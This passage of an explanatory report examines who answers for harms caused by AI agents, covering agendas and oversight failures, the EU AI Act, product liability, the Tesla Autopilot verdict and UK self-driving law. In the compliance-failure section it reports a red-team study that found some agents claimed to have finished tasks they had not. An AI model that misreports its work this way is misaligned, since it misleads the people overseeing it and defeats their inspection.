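This reply explains why a careful person can still owe an answer. A critic could accept that but argue that the driver owes the parents an answer as a matter of decency, without being responsible for the death. Kiener admits that he has no conclusive argument for strict answerability, but offers it as the best explanation of what the driver owes.

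Either way, strict answerability does not fill Matthias's gap, which is about blame. Kiener responds that if people could reliably demand and get answers, it is unclear why they would also need to blame someone, unless the answers revealed some fault. This reply is convincing when everyone was careful, because blame would then be unfair anyway.

### Four ways the arrangement can fail

Baum and colleagues identify four failures and say who must answer for each. Their term for the designer, the company behind the system, is "provider". Most of the examples below are this report's own.

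| Failure | What goes wrong | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda leaves out something the person's role required her to include | The research leader never wrote that students come before journalists | The person who set the agenda |
| Translation | The system does not turn the agenda into a form the agent can use | She writes that students usually come first, and the software keeps only a list of blocked senders | The designer |
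| Compliance | The agent does not follow the agenda | It forwards a manuscript that the agenda told it to keep private | The designer |
| Inspection | Nobody properly compares what the agent did with the agenda | She skips her weekly review, or nobody could read the log | The person if she skipped it, the designer if the log was unreadable |

Specification failures involve negligence, as do inspection failures on the person's side, so she may be to blame for them as well as answerable for them. A translation or compliance failure may be a malfunction for which nobody was at fault.

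Baum and colleagues consider compliance failures especially well documented. They cite a study by Shapira and colleagues, who attacked working agents to find their weaknesses and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not. Such false reports also undermine inspection by anyone who relies on them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that the details users would need to review are long and dense, and that agents produce them quickly across components that may later change or disappear.

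These failures are harder to tell apart in a dispute than in a table. If students lose their meetings, the research leader may say that the software ignored her instructions, and the designer may say that her wording was vague. Baum and colleagues do not say who has to prove which failure occurred. The fairest rule would require the designer to show how the software interpreted the leader's words, since she cannot see this herself. Criminal law sometimes requires defendants to prove a point in their own defence, and Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, draws on such rules in his wider account. The research leader could help by keeping dated versions of her agenda, so that an investigator does not face the gaps found in records of AI-written software.

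The hospital's case is harder because several people share the oversight. Suppose the director sets the escalation triggers so low that the agent calls the nurse 60 times an hour. The nurse is again confirming ratings she has no time to check, and the director should answer for a failure of specification. But the analysis by Baum and colleagues covers only cases where one person oversees one or more agents. They leave for later work institutions, groups of people who share oversight, and agents that negotiate with one another.

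### Why there may be too many people to ask

Kiener uses the example of a self-driving car in fog to show that many people can be answerable for the same harm. Carol designed the car's software, which speeds up when the road looks clear and sometimes mistakes a brief gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well on wet roads. The car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan both contributed to it and had a duty to guard against crashes, so both must answer for it. The same may be true of the testers, the interface designers, the safety consultants and the officials who check that the car meets the rules.

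Kiener requires only a contribution and a duty for someone to be responsible, so he finds many responsible people where Matthias found none. He calls this an *abundance* of responsibility. Both can be right about the same crash because they mean different things by responsibility.

Kiener agrees with Zimmerman that responsibility is not a fixed total, so one person's answerability does not reduce another's. The incompleteness theorem therefore does not threaten this view, which does not require each person's answerability to add up to one. But answerability has limits. If Carol had written a faulty backup program that never ran, she would not be answerable for the crash, because the program would have contributed nothing to it.

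Kiener argues that when many people are responsible, holding all of them answerable is impractical, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents may become so diffuse that it is ineffective. This is the problem of many hands again, and it could arise even if Kiener is right about who owes answers.

Baum and colleagues reply that this is a manageable question of whom to ask first. They are largely right, because asking one person first is much less unfair than punishing one person alone. The research leader's students know her and have never dealt with the software company, so she can answer first and refer them to the company for whatever she cannot explain. The company must then answer too. Kiener adds that someone who volunteers to take responsibility permits others to turn to her, so choosing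 her is no longer arbitrary. But somebody still has to make the company reply, and a moral duty to answer does not give the students the power to do that.

### Luck and paperwork

Suppose two research leaders write the same agenda, which doesn't mention students. In one group, the students happen to ask for meetings early and get them. In the other, they ask late and lose their supervision, so only the second leader faces complaints. Philosophers call it *moral luck* when people judge someone partly by results she did not control.

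Baum and colleagues accept that their account does not remove moral luck. Luck now affects whether the agenda covers the cases that arise, rather than whether the agent acts well on a particular occasion. But they argue that bad luck does not put a leader at fault, because a leader who could not have anticipated the problem still has an excuse.

This protects her from undeserved blame, but which of the two has to answer to unhappy students still depends on luck. That is tolerable because answering to them is a much smaller burden than blame. The greater danger is that a gap in an agenda looks obvious once it has done harm, so an investigator should judge the agenda by what its author could have known when she last revised it.

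An organisation could also write an impressive agenda and hold regular reviews without controlling the agent. Baum and colleagues call this "oversight theatre" and concede that nothing in their account prevents it. They hope their account makes it easier to recognise, because a real agenda contains reasons and a real inspection compares those reasons with patterns in what the agent did. They add that producing paperwork does not make the person any less answerable.

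The hospital could also test its agenda directly. If the director changes it so that patients over 80 must see a nurse sooner, the agent should start calling nurses sooner for them. If the agent's behavior doesn't change, her instructions are having no effect.

### Private users

Most subscribers to a personal agent have neither a research leader's experience of delegation nor a hospital's staff, but they do have some parts of an agenda. Dots start with built-in rules about when to act alone and when to ask, and users can add their own, according to Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*. iAfrica's *OpenAI Opens Its Dots AI Agent to ChatGPT Plus Subscribers* reports that OpenAI has since added a view where users can watch and stop tasks. Meta says that Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something, but Engadget's *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* describes a default setting that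 prompts for only some actions.

These controls cover limits and escalation triggers better than they cover considerations and inspection. A user who watches her agent book a table will not learn which friends' messages it has neglected for a month. She is also unlikely to read its logs regularly, because she bought the agent to save time.

The designer also decides how far each permission reaches. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants to Connect Dots AI Agent to New Users* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that Dots are now less likely to ask for permission the user has already given. Users will find this less tiring, but someone has to judge whether an old permission covers a new case. A woman who let her agent tell a plumber she would be late may not want it to cancel his visit.

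Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an arrangement that demands so much of an unsupported person will fail in practice, even if the technology is sound. They want tools that reduce the work, and they want employers and regulators to allow time for it. This is a reasonable reply for people who oversee agents at work, but it offers much less to private users, who have no employer to give them the time.

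The account leaves open whether designers should supply default agendas, but the designer of a consumer agent has in effect already written most of one. The designer should therefore answer for most specification failures, which the account would otherwise assign to the user. The user should still answer for what she decided, such as connecting her email account or allowing purchases. If the agent sends her friend an insulting reply, she owes the friend an apology, no matter who wrote the rule behind the reply.

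### Agents that nobody can oversee

Baum and colleagues set three conditions for the technology. People must be able to express the agenda as reasons with exceptions, check the agent's conduct against it, and revise it so that the changes take effect reliably and in time. A system that produces a million justifications no human can read fails, even if all of them are correct. They believe that current agents do not properly meet these conditions. They conclude that if high-risk agents need anticipatory oversight, nobody should deploy them until the conditions are met.

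The conclusion does not apply to an agent that books restaurants. A large randomised trial might show that fewer patients die with the waiting-room agent than with nurses alone, even though nobody can read the agent's logs. Baum and colleagues do not weigh the deaths that rejecting such an agent would cause.

Their own idea of answerability also allows an exception. The director could tell a dead patient's relatives about the trial, which is a serious reason for having used the agent. This answer would be incomplete, because an average can hide harm to a small group, such as patients who speak no English. She would also need to have looked for such harm, limited the agent to the kinds of patients in the trial and kept counting deaths afterwards. Without such evidence, she would have little to tell the relatives and should not have let the agent run the waiting room.

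## How courts and legislation divide liability

Relatives who get an honest answer from a hospital may still need money, and a court can order someone to pay even if nobody deserves blame. In the European Union, the AI Act sets out what companies and hospitals must do before anything goes wrong, while separate laws determine who compensates the victims.

### Who must make oversight possible

The AI Act calls the designer the "provider" and divides the work of oversight between provider and deployer. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official text of the law as amended in July 2026, requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. The provider can build the necessary measures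 into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. For example, a triage company could display the patient's notes beside each rating, or instruct the hospital to give nurses time to open them.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. A hospital that deploys an AI system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must follow the provider's instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend the system if the hospital has reason to think that using it as instructed may be dangerous.

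A nurse who has only a few seconds and a coloured label to go on hardly has "the necessary support" that Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires. But the article sets no minimum time for a check and leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies point to an organisational chart and assume it proves they have assigned oversight properly.

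Both articles place duties on organisations. Neither makes the nurse personally liable for missing a wrong rating or protects her from liability. They also leave open whether a hospital has done enough once it has chosen a competent nurse. National laws on negligence, employment and crime settle these questions. A prosecutor could use the nurse's training and authority as evidence that she should have caught the error, while her lawyer could use a missing training record to show that the hospital had failed her.

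The Act also requires a company that builds a triage tool on another firm's model to have a written agreement with that firm, covering the information and technical access the company needs to comply with the law. Such an agreement would make it harder for the company to claim it did not know about the model's weaknesses. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* argues that setting an AI agent's terms in advance can count as oversight under Article 14, but no court has yet had to decide whether it does.

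### Which of these duties apply now

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, such as those that decide on welfare benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety legislation.

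The triage tool could belong to either group. The European Commission's *Essential Services*, a page of official examples, puts systems that prioritise emergency-department patients in the first group if they perform no clinical assessment or diagnosis. But a tool that rates urgency from symptoms and vital signs arguably does assess patients, so it might count as a medical device, which the National Law Review places in the second group. These duties may therefore begin later for a tool that does more medical work, although medical device law applies in the meantime.

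A system already on the market when the rules take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the company can keep selling unchanged copies. A private hospital could apparently buy such a copy in 2030 without having any duties to its nurses under Article 26. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design stays the same.

The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the parts already applying include bans on certain uses of AI, duties for the makers of general-purpose models, transparency rules, and a duty to promote staff's understanding of AI. This last duty matters most to the nurse, but the July regulation weakened it. Employers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy", whereas now they must take measures to support it but do not have to guarantee that any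 particular person reaches a given level.

### Who compensates the relatives

Authorities can fine a company or hospital that breaks the AI Act, but the fine does not go to the victims. The Act gives some affected people a right to an explanation, but no right to compensation. To seek compensation, victims or their relatives have to rely mainly on product liability and negligence law.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they took every care. It expressly includes software and AI systems, which the 1985 directive it replaces did not mention. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. If the hospital bought its tool in 2025, the relatives would have to argue under the old rules that software counts as a product.

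Under the new rules, they must prove that the tool was defective and that the defect caused the death. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. One wrong rating may not prove a defect, since no triage method is perfect, but a tool that regularly overlooks chest pain would be a much clearer case.

A court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. The court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the relatives show that what they allege is likely. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* mentions only the first condition, but relatives who can show no more than that the tool is complicated would lose.

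The directive also makes a manufacturer liable to the victim for the full amount even if someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. The relatives could claim full compensation from the company even though the nurse never opened the notes. Whether the company could then recover part of it from the hospital would depend on national law.

In a defence that recalls Matthias's argument, the company escapes liability in most cases if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This test is stricter than whether its own engineers foresaw the error. The defence fails if a trial with elderly patients would have revealed the problem, even if the company never ran one.

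The hospital did not make the tool, so the directive does not normally cover its decision to give the nurse only a few seconds. A second proposal, the European Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, covered claims based on fault and would have helped the relatives with that part of the case. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the system's output. The relatives would still have had to prove that the hospital was at fault.

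The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it did so later that year. A claim against the hospital therefore depends on national negligence law. Relatives in one member state may find it much easier to obtain evidence than relatives in another, even if both hospitals used the same tool in the same way.

### A Florida jury divides the fault

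In *Benavides v. Tesla*, an American jury had to compare the fault of a careless operator with that of the designer of the system he relied on. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 60 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle and the two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

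Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, because he had his foot on the accelerator and was not looking at the road. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. McGee admitted his mistake but said he had expected the car to brake for an obstacle.

On 1 August 2025, the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the victims' losses at $129 million. Florida has largely abolished joint liability in negligence cases, so Tesla owed only its own share of this sum:

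0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought the company's total to about $243 million. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict.

The compensation followed the percentages of fault, so Tesla owed only a third of it, and the plaintiffs could not collect McGee's 67% from the company. They had already settled with him for an undisclosed amount, and few private drivers could pay $86 million. The punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, raised Tesla's total bill to almost six times its share of the compensation.

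The jury assigned Tesla 33% of the fault and the driver most of the rest. Awad and colleagues had feared that juries would excuse the carmaker because of the driver's mistake, but this one did not. The civil trial let jurors consider both the driver and the car's design, whereas the criminal case after the Tempe crash held only the operator responsible. But jurors do not have to explain their percentages, and another jury could have split the fault equally on the same evidence. Carmakers and hospitals therefore cannot tell from the verdict which precaution would have reduced Tesla's share.

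### Moving responsibility out of the driver's seat

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns some of the responsibility before any crash happens. It lets the government authorise a vehicle to drive itself in specified conditions if the vehicle passes a safety test. Authorised vehicles should generally be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, a company that takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives and is usually its manufacturer or software developer.

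The person in the driver's seat becomes a *user-in-charge*. The arrangement works roughly as follows:

1. The user switches on the authorised feature in conditions for which the government has approved it.
2. While the feature is on, she commits no driving offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. The authorities deal with the company instead, which they can fine or deprive of its authorisation.
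3. If the car needs her to take over, it must warn her clearly and give her enough time to respond.
4. Once that time has passed, she is responsible for the driving again, although the car must still be able to deal safely with a user who does not respond.

Under earlier British legislation, from 2018, the insurer compensates the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, including the manufacturer. Someone hit by a self-driving car therefore does not have to prove what was wrong with its software.

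The immunity has limits. The user must remain fit to drive, so she cannot get drunk or fall asleep, and she is still responsible for things like insurance and the condition of the car. She also loses the immunity if she ignores a proper warning. Above all, it covers only vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. It would not have protected McGee, because Autopilot required him to keep watching the road, nor would it protect a test driver like the one in Tempe. The Act does make it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse drivers about whether it can safely drive itself.

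In 2025, the government said it expected to bring the full Act into force in the second half of 2027, so there is no evidence yet about how the immunity works after a fatal crash.

A similar rule could help the nurse if a hospital let ratings take effect automatically. The company would be responsible for them in approved conditions, such as for adult patients, and the nurse would have to act only after a clear alert that left enough time to read the notes. But the tool would send no alert when it gave a wrong rating with high confidence. The company is responsible for such errors on the road, and a hospital would have to accept the same rule and stop blaming the nurse for missing them.

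### Requiring an overseer who may be unable to oversee

Where no such immunity exists, the law can make things worse by requiring a human overseer. Htin, a lawyer who works on AI governance, argues that legislation requires someone to be present without ensuring that they are able to oversee the system. A regulator who assigns people a task they cannot reliably perform in effect ensures that they will fail and become moral crumple zones, taking the blame for a system they had little control over.

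Article 14 of the AI Act requires a system that people can effectively oversee, and Article 26 requires that the people overseeing it have training, authority and support. But neither article requires a hospital to measure how many of the system's wrong ratings its nurses catch, so a hospital could conclude from its paperwork that it complies while its nurses miss most of them.

Htin examines the problem with a formula that the American judge Learned Hand used to define negligence. Someone is negligent if

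B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose one more triage nurse would cost the hospital €80,000 a year and reduce the chance of a preventable death that year by 20 percentage points. If a court values the loss at €1 million, the precaution is worth €200,000, and a hospital that saves the €80,000 is negligent.

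The formula gives a strange result for some AI systems. If a hospital buys a tool because it detects patterns in scans that no doctor can see, no amount of effort will let a doctor verify its findings. B is then practically infinite, so nobody is negligent for skipping the check. Htin takes this as a sign that courts need a new standard. A simpler answer is that courts should consider other precautions. For example, the hospital could compare the tool's past findings with later biopsies, at a finite cost and without doctors having to see the patterns themselves.

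Under Htin's proposal, a deployer would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the job for human abilities. For example, a judge might have to write down her own reasoning before seeing a computed risk score, and hospital staff would practise with a tool that gave wrong answers. If a harm was unexplained, courts would presume the developer negligent unless it showed that it had followed a recognised standard for managing risk. The developer and deployer would both have to monitor the system after release and report serious failures.

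These duties place the burden on the organisations that can do something about it. A developer can make a model easier to check once, which saves thousands of users from each struggling with an opaque one. The weak point is the defence based on a recognised risk standard, because a company could complete every form the standard requires and still sell a tool that nurses cannot check. The defence would be safer if the company also had to show results from a trial in which nurses looked for planted errors.

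### Partial liability for partial responsibility

*From liability gaps to liability overlaps* (Custers, Lahmann and Scott, 2025), a proposal from Leiden University, starts from the fact that each party usually controls only part of what happens. It defines a liability gap as a mismatch between who is legally liable and who is morally responsible. If lightning strikes someone and nobody pays, there is no gap, because nobody is morally responsible. There may be a gap when a drone swerves to avoid a passenger aircraft and injures a person on the ground, because people chose to build and fly the drone. There is also a gap when the law makes the wrong person pay, who may be the nearest operator.

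Custers and colleagues trace many gaps in liability to the idea that design, deployment and use are separate stages. In practice, a company updates its tool after delivery and learns from a hospital's data, while nurses' corrections may shape the next version. They therefore want courts to ask how much control each party had and make each pay in proportion. A party could argue that it was careful, could not have prevented the harm or gained nothing from the system, but only to the extent that these facts affect its share of liability.

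The most useful part of the proposal separates the duty to report a problem from the duty to solve it. An engineer who notices an environmental risk in a production process may have no power to change the process, but she can tell someone who does. In the hospital, a nurse who sees that the tool overlooks chest pain would have to report it. Once she had, she would have met her duty, and the company and the board would be responsible for what happened next. If she said nothing, she would be liable for her silence but not for the faulty software.

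Custers and colleagues propose reversing the burden of proof, so that everyone involved would be liable unless they could prove they had no control at all. They also say that designers, deployers and users should have *fiduciary duties*, the demanding duties of care and loyalty that a lawyer owes a client or a guardian owes a ward.

They admit four drawbacks:

- Companies may see the new duties as one more burden on top of their existing liabilities.
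- The risk of liability may discourage innovation and cooperation. Some people may even avoid learning how a system works so that they can later deny having had any control over it.
- The parties will argue about the size of their shares, and courts will need years of cases to develop consistent answers.
- Some systems may behave in ways that nobody could predict or influence, so some gaps will remain.

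The second drawback conflicts with the duty to report. A nurse who never looks for errors has none to report, and a manager who never asks about errors is less likely to hear of them. Custers and colleagues suggest compulsory training and clear policies. A court could also treat deliberate ignorance as a breach of the duty, as it might if a pilot skipped her checks.

The reversed burden of proof is a more serious problem for the nurse. She can press "reject", so she cannot prove that she had no control at all, even if she saw only a coloured label. Her share of the liability might be tiny, but she would need a lawyer to show that. The proposal would protect her better if it reversed the burden only for companies and hospitals, which hold the records. Custers and colleagues saw the AI Liability Directive as a step towards their proposal, so its withdrawal leaves the proposal with less support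 in current law.

If the triage company had fiduciary duties, the law would have to specify whether the hospital or the patient comes first. A lawyer owes loyalty to her client, but the company's paying customer is the hospital, whose interest in shorter queues may conflict with a patient's interest in a careful check. Custers and colleagues also acknowledge that fiduciary duty comes from common-law countries and may change its meaning when legislators elsewhere adopt it.

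### Three rules for the same death

Suppose the relatives lose €1 million, and a court assigns 50% of the fault to the company, 40% to the hospital and 10% to the nurse. How much each party pays would depend heavily on which of three liability rules applied.

| Rule | Who pays the relatives | Who has reason to take care | Is the nurse protected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint liability | Any party at fault may have to pay the full €1 million and then recover from the others | Everyone at fault, but mostly those with money or insurance | Only if the hospital pays for her |
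| Proportional shares | The company pays €500,000, the hospital €400,000 and the nurse €100,000 | Each party, according to the share it expects | Partly, since she owes no more than her share |
| Strict liability for a defective tool | The company pays the full €1 million, careful or not | Mainly the company | From this claim, yes, but relatives can still sue her for negligence |

The differences are greatest when a defendant cannot pay. If the company is bankrupt and uninsured, joint liability lets the relatives collect everything from the hospital, which then pays the company's half as well as its own. With proportional shares, the relatives lose €500,000. With strict liability, their claim is against a company that cannot pay, and they must start again by proving that the hospital was negligent.

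Joint liability makes the hospital, rather than the patient, bear the risk of the company's bankruptcy. This can seem harsh when the hospital was only 40% at fault, but it is fairer because the hospital chose the company and could have insisted on seeing proof of insurance, whereas the patient could do neither. The same reasoning does not apply to the nurse, who chose neither the tool nor the company but could in theory face a bill for the full €1 million.

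Proportional liability gives the other parties a reason to exaggerate the nurse's mistake, even though it seems kinder to her. Each percentage point of blame that the company's lawyers shift to her saves the company €10,000, just as Tesla would have saved money if the jury had blamed McGee alone. Under joint liability, the company gains much less from shifting blame, because the relatives can still demand the full amount from the company, which would then have to recover the nurse's share from somebody able to pay.

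Strict liability gives the company a reason to look for errors before release and spares the relatives from having to investigate what the company's engineers knew. It gives the hospital little reason to hire another nurse, unless the company can later recover money from a hospital that ignored its instructions. It also doesn't compensate the relatives of a patient who dies because the nurse had no time to read the notes, if the tool was as safe as anyone could expect.

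Htin prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because strict liability could make developers pay for every later misuse of their models and discourage people from publishing models openly. This objection only partly fits the EU's directive, which requires a defect and excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It is stronger against a rule that would make developers pay for all harm involving their systems.

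A legal system can also combine these rules. The company could be strictly liable for a defective tool and the hospital liable for negligent staffing. If both contributed to the harm, the relatives could claim the whole sum from either. European law already allows something close to this in many cases. The hospital, as the nurse's employer, would pay for her ordinary mistakes, and many legal systems restrict its right to recover that money from her. Each organisation would then have a financial reason to fix the part it controls.

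None of this would stop a prosecutor from charging the nurse. An insurer or employer can pay damages, but cannot serve her sentence or restore her licence to practise. To protect her from prosecution, legislators would need something closer to the British immunity for users-in-charge, so that she would not be criminally liable for confirming a wrong rating if the hospital gave her no realistic way to recognise the error. This immunity would not cover a nurse who had the notes and several minutes to read them but confirmed the rating without doing so.
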